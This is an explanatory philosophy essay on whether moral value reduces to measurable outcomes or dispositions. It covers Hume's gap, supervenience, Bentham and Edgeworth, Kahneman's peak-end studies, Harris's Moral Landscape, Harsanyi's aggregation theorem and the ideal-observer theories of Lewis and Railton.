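# Reducing moral value to measurable outcomes and dispositions, and the objections to it

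## What a reduction of moral value claims

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are about and what sort of fact, if any, could make them true. It differs from normative ethics, which is the study of which acts are right and which lives are worth living. One metaethical view, which philosophers call a reduction of the moral to the non-moral, is that moral facts are the same as certain ordinary facts. Goodness might turn out to be pleasure, for example, or rightness might turn out to be whatever well-informed people would approve of. Measuring the pleasure or the approval would then be measuring the value itself.

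Most reductions are forms of moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts. Aristotle and the Confucians leaned toward this view, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), it became a distinct doctrine only in 1903, when the philosopher G. E. Moore attacked it. His attack shaped the subject for most of a century. Philosophers began developing new versions of naturalism in the 1980s, and it is now one of the most popular views in metaethics.

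### Is and ought

On the evening before an operation, a frightened patient asks a nurse whether people die of it. Some do, and the nurse knows that this patient's chances are worse than most. "Nobody has any trouble with this one," the nurse says, and the patient calms down and sleeps.

Many of the claims one could make about that evening are descriptive, meaning they concern how things are, such as that the nurse's sentence was false, that the nurse knew it, and that the patient's pulse slowed. A normative claim concerns what is good, right, required or supported by reasons, such as that the nurse ought to have told the truth. Words like "pink" and "wrong" are easy to sort, but words like "cruel" and "brave" are harder because they seem to describe and evaluate at once.

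The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed that moral writers report what is and is not the case, then suddenly start saying what ought to be. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume asked how it could follow from premises that lack it. Later philosophers turned his question into the thesis that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. For example, "the lie calmed the patient" does not entail "the nurse did right". One has to add a premise such as "whatever calms a patient is right", which a critic of the nurse would dispute.

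Some apparent exceptions are trivial. "The sun is yellow" entails "either the sun is yellow or murder is wrong", which contains a moral word but gives no guidance on how to act. The American philosopher John Searle offered a more serious case. He argued that "Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars" entails "Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars", because promising is by definition taking on an obligation. Philosophers still argue about whether an obligation under the rules of promising is a moral one.

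Hume's gap, however, does not refute reduction, because it concerns which sentences logically follow from which, while a reduction concerns what moral words refer to. "The glass contains H2O" does not by logic alone entail "the glass contains water" either, and someone who had never heard of chemistry could accept one and doubt the other. The inference is valid once we add the premise that water is H2O. A reductionist wants to add a premise of the same form, such as that rightness is identical to maximising happiness. Hume's point does show that someone has to argue for that premise, because no quantity of measurements will contain it.

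### Three claims under one name

A fact is usually called "natural" if broadly scientific methods can investigate it. This definition is serviceable, but there is no generally accepted test for which methods are scientific. Heathwood (2013), in *Reductionism in Ethics*, also objects that it reverses the order of explanation, since he thinks a thing is open to scientific study because it is natural. He prefers to call a property natural if it has causal effects, or if people can discover it through the senses and by inference from what they sense.

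Sources also disagree about scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "moral naturalism" for views on which moral facts hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. Heathwood's classification of reductions also includes theories that tie moral properties to the reactions of some observer. The wider use is more convenient, since "good is what informed people would value" is as much a reduction as "good is pleasure".

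More confusion comes from running together three claims that naturalists make:

- Moral words can be defined in non-moral words.
- Moral properties are identical to natural properties.
- People can come to know moral facts by broadly scientific methods.

Someone can hold any one of these claims without holding all of them, and the claim about words is even in tension with the claim about methods. If "good" simply means "pleasurable", then the basic principle of ethics is analytic (true by the meaning of its words), and a person could learn it by thinking about the word. Experiments could still show which things are pleasurable, but they wouldn't be needed to establish the principle. The American philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau holds that natural facts entirely constitute moral facts, but he calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks moral knowledge comes from intuition and reflection.

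A moral property could be identical to a natural one even if moral words can't be defined in natural terms. "Water is H2O" is a synthetic truth because the meaning of "water" does not contain it, and chemists had to discover it. A synthetic naturalist thinks the identity between a moral property and a natural one is also synthetic. The distinction between properties and words matters because Moore's argument that "is it good?" always remains an open question applies most directly to definitions.

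The standard example of a reduction is "goodness is pleasure". Heathwood defines reductionism as the view that moral facts or properties are identical to ones that non-moral vocabulary can express, and "pleasure" is presumably non-moral vocabulary. The reduction is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that all and only pleasant things are good. That claim is about which things have value, and a philosopher who thinks goodness is a further, irreducible property could accept it. If the reduction is true, goodness is not a further property that pleasant things have.

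The plausibility of a reduction therefore depends on normative ethics, specifically on which things are good in themselves. If only pleasure is good in itself, the reductionist can simply identify goodness with the property of being pleasure. But if knowledge is also good in itself, Heathwood observes, the reductionist seems committed to identifying goodness with the property of being either pleasure or knowledge. That property looks artificial, and it omits whatever pleasure and knowledge have in common.

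Even in the neat case, philosophers use "reduces to" for two relations. One is identity, which runs both ways, so if goodness is pleasure, pleasure is goodness. But people who talk of reducing one thing to another usually mean that the reduced thing is less basic, and that relation runs only one way. The Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with the view that rightness is conducing to pleasure. On that view, rightness is identical to the whole complex, conducing-to-pleasure, and is less basic than pleasure, which is one of its ingredients. The identity claim is the core of the dispute and the target of the objections.

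Nicholas Sturgeon, a Cornell realist, accepts that moral facts are "nothing but natural facts" but denies that anything follows about "reductive definitions in some distinctive nonmoral vocabulary". Asked which natural property goodness is, he can answer that it is goodness. This would be evasive if every natural property had a second name in simpler terms, but the Cornell realists offer health as a counterexample. Health has known causes (food, water, the absence of disease) and known effects (energy, long life), and doctors recognise it by its signs, yet no short description in physical terms is synonymous with "healthy". A healthy alien might share no physical structure with a healthy human. If goodness is like health, it is natural and discoverable but cannot be translated into simpler terms or simply read off an instrument, so this sort of naturalism offers little support for replacing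 moral judgement with measurement.

### What a reduction would explain

Heathwood lists several attractions of reduction. The simplest is that a reduction explains what moral properties are, while rival views must leave this unexplained. Two others have been more important in arguments for reduction.

One argument starts from a pattern that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose a bank manager wrongly embezzles a client's money, and imagine a second act with the same sum stolen, the same method, the same betrayal of trust and the same consequences, except that the second act was right. *Supervenience in Ethics*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that presents this case, concludes that such a second act seems impossible. Philosophers say that the moral supervenes on the natural, meaning that there can be no moral difference without some natural difference. In the nurse's case, if two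 evenings matched in every natural respect, the lie could not be permissible on one and impermissible on the other.

Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, gives the logical form:

$$\Box(\forall F \in \alpha)(\forall x)\,[Fx \rightarrow (\exists G \in \beta)(Gx \wedge \Box(\forall y)(Gy \rightarrow Fy))]$$

Here α is the family of moral properties, β is the family of base properties, and the box means "necessarily". The formula means that whenever a thing has a moral property, it also has some base property, possibly a very complicated one, such that anything else with that base property must have the moral property too. Without the inner box, rightness could go with happiness in one possible world and with obedience to duty in another, as long as each world was internally consistent. The formula describes how moral properties vary with base properties but doesn't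 explain why they do.

Naturalists can easily explain why there is no moral difference without a natural difference. If moral properties are natural properties, a moral difference is a natural difference. Non-naturalists, who think moral properties are of their own kind, have to explain why two quite different kinds of property are linked in this way in every possible world. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, concluded that they have few attractive options. As Väyrynen sets out the objection, non-naturalists must accept a brute necessary connection between distinct properties, and accepting one counts significantly against a theory.

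Some non-naturalists reply that supervenience is built into moral concepts, so that anyone who denied it would show a poor grasp of "good". Väyrynen answers that even if the concept of a magnet included attracting iron, we would still need to explain how magnets attract it. Other non-naturalists appeal to moral laws that connect moral properties to the properties they supervene on, which raises the question of why those laws hold. Kit Fine, Gideon Rosen and others reject supervenience in its full strength and say that moral principles hold with a weaker kind of necessity.

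Sturgeon's position is awkward for his own side. He accepts supervenience and calls his reasons "parochial", since he believes it because he is a naturalist and sees no reason why anyone else should. If he is right, it cannot persuade the unconverted. He is probably too modest here, as the bank manager case convinces plenty of people who have no view about naturalism. But the advantage is limited in another way. "Goodness is pleasure" explains supervenience, and "goodness is what informed people would approve of" explains it exactly as well, so the pattern cannot tell anyone which reduction to believe. (Frank Jackson has tried to get from supervenience to the identity itself, with the help of a disputed premise about when two properties are one.)

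The other attraction of reduction is that it offers a reply to debunking arguments, which try to discredit moral beliefs by tracing their origins. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that people's psychological attitudes explain their moral beliefs without appeal to moral facts. J. L. Mackie pointed out that moral beliefs cluster by culture. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution has had a tremendous influence on what humans value, and challenges realists to explain how that influence relates to the independent truths about value they believe in. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so if moral truth is something else entirely, it would be remarkable luck for selection to have led anyone towards it.

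Naturalists can accept the whole causal explanation of moral beliefs and add that some of the causes are moral facts. Sturgeon, for example, holds that Hitler's depravity was a real feature of his character, and that it explains both what he did and why people think he was evil. David Copp holds that being good is the same as promoting social cooperation. On his view, if evolution inclined people to think well of whatever helps them cooperate, it inclined them to think well of what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many debunkers now direct their arguments only at non-naturalists.

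That concession may be too generous. Copp's reply works if goodness is conduciveness to cooperation, but a debunker can ask how he knows that it is. Presumably part of the evidence is that the identification fits people's existing moral convictions, which are the ones the debunker doubts. Human altruism also tends to stop at a small circle of family and friends. If evolution explains this too, then it is not a reliable guide to goodness even by Copp's standard, and some of the convictions it produced must be rejected. So the reply shows that a naturalist can consistently believe both the evolutionary history and the moral claims, but it gives no independent grounds for identifying goodness with conduciveness to cooperation.

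Sturgeon faces a further difficulty because he refuses to translate moral terms into nonmoral ones. Critics say that the psychological facts underlying Hitler's depravity fully explain his conduct, leaving nothing for the depravity to explain. A reductionist can dismiss this objection, because they hold that the depravity is one of those psychological facts. Sturgeon doesn't identify the two, so he has to justify including the moral explanation as well.

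People who believe that all facts are natural do not have to accept moral naturalism. Copp notes in *Morality in a Natural World* that they can instead be expressivists, who take moral judgements to express attitudes, or error theorists, who take them to be attempts to state facts that do not exist.

### What one would measure in the nurse's lie

Heathwood's examples of what morality might be reduced to include minimising suffering, winning the approval of an ideal observer, and acting in accord with natural human function. Three families of theory are based on roughly these ideas, and each would require us to look for something different on the ward.

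On an outcome account, we would measure how much better or worse off the lie left the patient and everyone else it affected than the truth would have. On a dispositional account, we would measure how people would respond to the lie if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. On a character account, we would measure how the nurse tends to behave with many patients over many evenings, and this lie would be one piece of evidence about the nurse's honesty or kindness.

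The results can differ. The lie might give the patient a better night and do no later harm, even if the patient, fully informed, would not have wanted it. The nurse who told it might also be scrupulously honest with everyone else.

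## Value as a quantity of pleasure, satisfied preference or welfare

On an outcome account, the nurse's lie was right if it left people better off than the truth would have. To judge that, someone has to decide what being better off consists in, measure it in each person and combine the results. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a procedure for all of this in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), and many later theories are attempts to repair part of it.

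### Bentham's sum and Edgeworth's instrument

Bentham counted only pleasure and pain. He thought the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time ("propinquity"). To judge an act, one also needs its fecundity (the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow), its purity (the chance that sensations of the opposite kind won't) and its extent (the number of people it affects). The procedure is to subtract the pains from the pleasures for each person affected, then add up the balances.

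Bentham gave no formula. But if *I* is the intensity of a sensation (negative for pain), *d* its duration and *p* its probability, the natural reading is

$$V=\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}\,I_{ik}\,d_{ik}$$

where *i* runs over people and *k* over each person's sensations. Fecundity and purity need no terms of their own because they only concern further sensations, which the sum already includes. Propinquity is missing because it is hard to say why it belongs. A toothache next year may hurt exactly as much as one today, and no examination of the toothache will show whether its distance in time makes it matter less.

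A clock can measure how long a pleasure lasts and a census can count the people it reaches, but its intensity is harder to measure. Bentham claimed that people already use his calculus when they value land, since the price depends on how long the owner will have it, how certain possession is and how soon it comes. But his example leaves out the main element of the calculus, since he conceded that nobody valuing land considers how intense the pleasures from it will be, because that depends on what the owner will do with it.

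The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth tried to supply it in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. He asked readers to imagine a "psychophysical machine", or hedonimeter, that continuously traces the height of someone's pleasure on a moving surface. The person's happiness between two times is the area under the curve:

$$H_i=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}u_i(t)\,dt$$

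For a population, one adds the areas.

Edgeworth admitted that the equality of these units was "a first principle incapable of proof", but he argued that if one barely perceptible increment were more pleasant than another, it would contain at least two increments and so would not be barely perceptible. This is close to a definition, and it doesn't show that one person's smallest increment feels as large as another's. Edgeworth simply extended the principle to everyone. He added that we judge other people's pleasures less accurately than our own, but can make up for this by averaging many observations.

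Averaging removes random errors but not an error that all the observers share. Edgeworth thought a wide average proved that people who exercise a "higher intellect" have a greater capacity for pleasure, but Victorian scholars might easily have agreed on this and been wrong. The belief mattered because he compared people to engines of differing efficiency competing for fuel, and inferred that those more capable of pleasure should get more of the means to it.

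### Pleasure at the time and pleasure in memory

Most twentieth-century economists gave up on measuring pleasure and inferred the utility of an outcome from people's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call this "decision utility" and contrast it with "experienced utility", which is how good or bad an experience feels. In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so he has no preference between them. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him, although the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

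Kahneman and his co-authors propose to measure experienced utility by asking people to rate each moment as it happens. They then lay down three conditions for the total. Adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged, improving a moment never lowers it, and replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better. They prove that these conditions hold if and only if the total ranks experiences by

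$$U=\int v(u(t))\,dt,\qquad v(0)=0$$

where *u* is the momentary rating and *v* is a function that never decreases as the rating rises. The function is necessary because a pain that someone rates at 8 need not be twice as bad as one they rate at 4. To find *v*, somebody has to judge, for instance, whether five minutes at 8 is as bad as ten minutes at 4. The dial readings don't contain the answer.

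The total pleasure or pain people feel during an experience can differ from the total they remember. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students put the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters warmed the water by about a degree. For most of them, the warmer water still hurt, but less. The students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14, and their ratings at 60 seconds were almost identical in the two trials (8.44 and 8.34). The experimenters then had them choose which trial to repeat.

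Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points at the end, 17 chose it, compared with five of the other 11. In a replication without the running reports, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but made little use of that knowledge, and one said the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense."

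Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea by randomly assigning 682 outpatients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients in the second group reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated the whole procedure less uncomfortable (4.4 against 4.9). Over about five years, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others. That difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reasons for the procedure and its findings.

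The colonoscopy trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water study that an experience with more total pain can leave a better memory, though it is often cited for this. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average (27.6 minutes against 26.8), and their average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying average duration by average pain gives a total of about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the ordinary one, which is no real difference. An extra minute of mild pain still adds to a patient's total, but comparing the two groups can't show this.

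The general finding about memory has largely held up. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and found that the worst (or best) moment and the last one strongly predict how people evaluate an experience afterwards, with a correlation of 0.58. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well.

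An average can rank experiences differently from a sum. In an earlier experiment that the cold-water paper describes, people judged a series of discomfort ratings 2-5-8 to be much worse than 2-5-8-4. The second series has more total discomfort (19 against 15) but a lower average (4.75 against 5). Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, defines a person's happiness over a period as an average. The average and the sum rank periods of equal length the same way, but they can rank a short life and a long one differently.

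The experimenters make a good argument that the students' choice was a mistake. They doubt that any student offered a towel after 60 seconds would have refused it, and when people see a long and a short series side by side, they almost always pick the one with less pain. By the students' own standards, then, the extra 30 seconds made things worse.

The hospital case is harder because a better memory might bring a patient back for a test that saves their life. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less*, saw a moral problem for doctors here, while Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, denied that the results pose any serious dilemma. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, objects that a doctor who prolongs the pain without telling the patient takes an important decision away from them, and that telling them might spoil the effect. Neither the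 total of momentary pain nor the total of remembered pain accounts for consent, and the same objection applies to the nurse.

### Counting satisfied preferences

Another way to define welfare is to count satisfied preferences instead of feelings. On this view, an outcome is good for someone to the extent that it gives them what they prefer, even if they never notice. If the patient would rather know the risk, the nurse's lie frustrates that preference even if the patient sleeps well and never finds out.

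A choice between two things shows only which one a person prefers. To measure how much they prefer it, economists use a method based on gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose a patient would most like to hear the truth gently, would next prefer reassurance, and would least like to hear the truth bluntly. The best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If the patient is indifferent between certain reassurance and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best option and a 30% chance of the worst, reassurance scores 0.7. The method only works for people whose choices under risk are consistent. It also mixes strength of preference with attitude to risk, since reassurance will score higher for a cautious patient than for a bold one who likes it equally well.

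This version respects people's own views of their lives, and it doesn't need a hedonimeter. However, it also counts preferences that rest on mistakes. Most of the cold-water students preferred the longer trial, so giving them the shorter one would have spared them pain but frustrated their preference. Peter Railton and others therefore count only what a person would want with full information, but this replaces the person's actual preferences with a claim about what they would want in circumstances that may never arise.

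### Harris's science of well-being

The American neuroscientist Sam Harris uses a deliberately broad notion of welfare in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). He argues that values are facts about the well-being of conscious creatures, that well-being depends on the state of the world and of brains, and that science can therefore determine values. The landscape of the title is the space of possible experience, where the peaks are the heights of well-being and the valleys are the worst suffering. In a passage that *Philosophy Now* quotes, he calls concern for well-being "the only intelligible basis for morality and values".

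Warren, in *The Worst Possible Misery for Anyone*, separates the obvious truth that moral judgements should take account of scientific findings from the stronger claim Harris needs, that science also supplies the values. Almost everybody accepts that someone deciding whether capital punishment is just should look at how courts apply it. The physicist Sean Carroll rejects the stronger claim. In *The Moral Landscape*, a review of Harris's book of the same name, Carroll (2011) holds that morality depends on science but is not part of it, because no experiment tests a judgement about what should happen.

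Harris's main defence is an analogy with medicine. In his *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape* (2011), he imagines someone objecting that doctors have never proved scientifically that health is good, that they couldn't persuade a person who wanted to be ill, and that "health" has no rigorous definition. Nobody concludes from this that there is no science of medicine, and Harris asks why the science of morality should have to meet a higher standard.

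The analogy answers critics who demand proof that well-being matters before anyone may study it. But it doesn't show that medical research established the value of health, and presumably the research didn't. Ryan Born made a related point in the essay that won *The Moral Landscape Challenge*, a contest for criticisms of Harris's book. Born, quoted in the Why Evolution Is True blog post *Sam Harris and the Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014), argues that the starting assumptions of ordinary science don't fix its answers in advance, whereas moral axioms do. A physicist who trusts evidence doesn't yet know what the evidence will be, but someone who assumes that only well-being matters has already taken a side against people who think that promises or rights matter too.

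In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape* (2014), Harris replies that every science presupposes some values, such as respect for evidence and logic, and that this does not undermine it. This is true, but his opponents, who share his respect for evidence, dispute the claim that only well-being matters.

Harris also dismisses the problem of measurement too quickly. When the biologist Jerry Coyne asked how the well-being of individuals and of whole societies could be put on one scale, Harris answered that this was "simply not a problem for my thesis", in an email that the blog Why Evolution Is True published as *Harris responds to Blackford* (2011). He usually argues that a question can have an answer in principle even if nobody can find it in practice, such as how many birds are now in flight. But everyone knows what counting the birds would involve. For a point on the moral landscape to have a height,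 there must be a way to combine many people's well-being into one number, and Harris hasn't said how to do this.

### Why adding people together is harder than measuring them

How much information a number carries depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, and any relabelling that keeps the order is equally correct. An interval scale also makes differences meaningful, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as the one used for length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense and only the unit is arbitrary.

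Suppose the nurse's patient has a family, who would use the evening to say what they want to say if they knew the risk. Someone measures how well each outcome goes for the patient and for the family, and gets the numbers in the first columns here:

| | Patient | Family | Total | Total with the family's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Truth | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

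If the numbers are only ordinal, the totals mean nothing. Changing the patient's 3 to a 5 would still rank the truth below the lie for the patient, but the truth would then have the higher total, 9 to 8.

With interval scales, adding 10 to both of the family's numbers changes the totals but not the verdict, because each option gains the same 10. Changing the unit, however, can change the verdict. If one records the family's welfare in units half as large, its numbers double while the patient's stay the same. The lie won by 8 to 7, but now the truth wins by 11 to 10, even though nothing measured about the patient or the family has changed.

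A ratio scale for each person doesn't let us add across people, since its unit is still arbitrary. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin derive a scale of this kind. To add across people, we need to know how a unit on one person's scale compares with a unit on another's. In this case, the patient loses 3 units from hearing the truth and the family gains 2, so telling the truth gives the better total if a family unit is worth more than one and a half patient units.

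The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that observation cannot establish comparisons of satisfaction between people. We can test whether a person prefers tea to coffee by offering both, but no choice two people make will show whether one gets more satisfaction from tea than the other. Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who, on hearing Bentham's principle, said he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't see how to refute him by observation. He concluded that economists who treat people's capacities for satisfaction as equal are making an ethical assumption, perhaps a very good one, and should not present it as a scientific result.

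There is some evidence against Robbins. Kahneman and colleagues report an earlier colonoscopy study in which an observer watched 53 patients and estimated their discomfort every minute. The estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. That correlation would be surprising if everyone used a private scale, but it mainly shows that people with similar expressions and behaviour give similar reports. Someone who felt everything twice as strongly, but had always shown and reported it in the ordinary way, would fit the data just as well.

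John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, gave the best-known reply in 1955. He pointed out that people compare one another's welfare all the time by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. He thought it unreasonable to suppose a hidden difference in feeling between two people who behave alike and have similar bodies and histories, since scientists generally don't postulate differences without evidence. One of them could feel everything twice as strongly as the other, but the mere possibility is not a reason to believe it.

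Harsanyi also proved a theorem about adding. Suppose that each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the usual conditions for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Then society's ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$W=\sum_i a_i\,u_i$$

The result is striking because the assumptions don't mention addition. But it doesn't determine the weights *a*, and doubling the family's weight has the same effect as doubling its numbers. The theorem gives utilitarians a reason to add, but they still need Harsanyi's argument about similarity to know what to add. That argument seems good enough for two patients on the same ward. It helps less with an infant, an adult with severe dementia or an animal, where there are too few similarities to rely on.

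### What the measurements leave open

Suppose the nurse had a hedonimeter that measured everyone's pleasure in a common unit. The nurse could then find out how much pleasure each option would produce and for whom, which would correct many bad guesses. But the nurse still wouldn't know whether to count pleasure or satisfied preference, or whether what the patient remembers matters more than what happens on the evening itself. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their analysis applies where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion.

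The nurse would also have to decide whose welfare to include. If the family is three people and each of them scores 2 under the lie and 4 under the truth, the truth has the larger total, 15 to 12. Future patients might also count, if the lie will make them trust nurses less. The numbers can also be combined in ways other than addition. With the original figures, the family scores 2 under the lie, while nobody scores below 3 under the truth. Under a rule that favours whoever is worst off, the nurse should therefore tell the truth, although the lie has the larger sum.

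A reductionist can reply that many verdicts stay the same under every reasonable way of doing the sum. An act that makes everyone worse off is worse whatever units we choose. Even the nurse's lie comes out better than the truth in the two-party sum as long as a family unit is worth less than one and a half patient units, so a rough comparison may be enough. This is a fair answer to Robbins, though it doesn't help with disputes about what to count.

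The reductionist's best answer to those disputes is that the choices are part of the theory of what goodness is, and that no science gets its theory from measurements alone. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagreed in between. Physicists couldn't find out which was right just by taking more readings. They needed a theory of heat, and nobody thinks this makes temperature a matter of opinion. Similarly, "goodness is the sum of everyone's pleasure" might be a synthetic identity, justified by making the best overall sense of what we know about goodness.

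This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the need for such choices refutes reduction by itself. But rival theories of temperature made different predictions about gases and engines, which a physicist with no prior opinion about temperature could check. The sum, the average and the rule that favours the worst off all predict the same hedonimeter readings, so people choose between them by asking which verdicts seem right, for example whether it is acceptable to give more to those who enjoy things more. Many reductionists accept such moral convictions as evidence, but doing so means using moral judgement to select the quantity before anyone starts measuring it.

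## Value as what people would value under ideal conditions

Anyone who identifies goodness with a quantity has to choose the quantity, usually by consulting moral convictions. On a dispositional account, the choice depends instead on the people whose values are in question. Pleasure is good if they would value it once they knew enough about it, and the same test applies to friendship or to the truth about an operation. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions hold, even if they never do. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a patient can be disposed to want the truth without ever having the chance to ask for it.

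David Lewis gave the idea its best-known form in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989). He proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This is only a schema until someone explains what attitude valuing is, what sorts of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the proposal is a definition or something weaker.

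### Lewis's answers

Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. Valuing can't be believing that something is good, because value would then be defined in terms of itself. It also can't be plain desire, because an addict may desire a drug without desiring to desire it, and few people would say that he values it. The difference between the addict's desiring the drug and his valuing it is an ordinary psychological fact about him.

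It isn't obvious why a desire about desires should count for more than a stronger desire for the thing itself. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) notes that the philosopher Michael Smith made this complaint. A second-order desire can also have the wrong source. If a millionaire offered a prize to anyone who wanted to eat mud, people who needed the money would want to have that desire, but this wouldn't make eating mud any better. Lewis presumably has to add that people must want the desire because of what it is a desire for.

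The things that can be values are the things people can desire to desire, which include states of the world and ways for a person to be. The nurse may care about being honest, for instance, which is different from caring how much honesty there is in the world. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that Lewis called such aims egocentric, in a broad sense that covers concern for one's family, country or planet. Lewis also thought that consequentialism, which derives right action from the goodness of outcomes, was "all wrong as everyday ethics". So the theory could establish that honesty is a value and still leave open whether the nurse may tell one lie to prevent five.

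Lewis's ideal condition is the fullest imaginative acquaintance with a thing that a human being can have. As Sobel describes it, this requires imagining the thing accurately, but not knowing every true proposition, so a patient could meet the condition without having read the hospital's accounts. Lewis defended the condition by pointing to what people already do. When they are unsure whether they would value a life in another country, they try to imagine it in detail, and they trust their reaction more when they have imagined it well.

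Lewis thought that when people call something a value, they take "we" to include as many people as they can defensibly claim. They would like to claim that all of humanity is disposed to value it. If that is false, they can limit the claim to everyone alive now, then to the people in the conversation, and finally to themselves. Value is therefore relative only if people's dispositions differ, and Lewis left open whether they do.

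Lewis offers the schema as an analytic definition, though not an obvious one, and he conceded to J. L. Mackie that nothing may fit the word "value" perfectly. But if the definition is right, it seems that different things would have been valuable if people had had different dispositions. Suppose people had been disposed to value cruelty to the sick, however vividly they imagined it. It is hard to believe that cruelty would then have been good. One reply is that "we" refers to people as they actually are, and actual people don't value cruelty, even when it occurs in that imaginary world. Lewis says the theory doesn't quite imply that other things would have been values, but "it comes too close for comfort". He is right to be uncomfortable, since the people in the imaginary world could use the same reply to show that kindness in our world is worthless.

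### Whose reactions count

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth filled in the schema differently, proposing that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts and imagines them vividly, has no stake in the outcome and no special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. If two such observers could disagree about the nurse's lie, the lie would be neither right nor wrong by Firth's definition.

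Richard Brandt was more interested in people's own desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly attends to the relevant facts. A fear of all dogs that began with one bite would probably fade under this treatment, while a love of music probably wouldn't. Of these proposals, Brandt's is the closest to something a psychologist could try. But vividness can destroy harmless desires too. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who dwelt vividly enough on other people's digestion might lose all wish to eat in company, which wouldn't show that the wish was irrational.

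In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) first defines what is good for one person and then what is right. He imagines giving an actual person, A, full information, an unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends, and calls the result A+. What is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want A to want if A+ were going to be in A's position.

His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie, although he finds them unappealing.

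Railton thinks that facts about what is good for people can help explain what happens to them. Tad, a traveller with the same illness as Lonnie, happens to want clear fluids and recovers first. Lonnie eventually buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and feels better. After several trips he comes to want such drinks when he is ill, without ever learning why they help. Railton concludes that trial and error can bring people's wants closer to their interests. He also predicts, among other things, that people usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and that they agree most about value where they are most alike. He doesn't claim to know that these predictions are true, and he stresses that many people live and die without noticing some of their deepest interests.

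For the second step, Railton asks what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. By "rational" he means efficient in achieving what is good for those affected. This brings back the problem of adding up what is good for different people. Railton admits that to deal with it he needs a strong assumption, namely that fully informed people would largely agree about whether it would matter more to be A and have one of A's interests satisfied, or to be B and have one of B's satisfied.

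Railton argues that rightness also has effects. A society that discounts some group's interests will tend to produce discontent, even if everyone in it believes that it is just, and this discontent may push the society towards counting those interests. He does not promise progress, and observes that plantation slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted for centuries. The historical pattern is evidence that people resist when others ignore their interests. It is weaker evidence that rightness consists in counting everyone's interests *equally*, because a group with enough power to make trouble could win concessions under almost any moral theory.

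Smith wanted more than Railton offers. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the 1989 symposium that included Lewis's paper, Smith, Lewis and Johnston disagreed about how far rational people would converge. Smith borrows the philosopher Philippa Foot's example of the citizens of Leningrad, who fought for their city because they loved it, but didn't think a Berliner who loved Berlin was making a mistake. Smith argues that caring about justice is different. People who care about it think that others should too, and would be alarmed to discover that their concern was merely a product of where they grew up.

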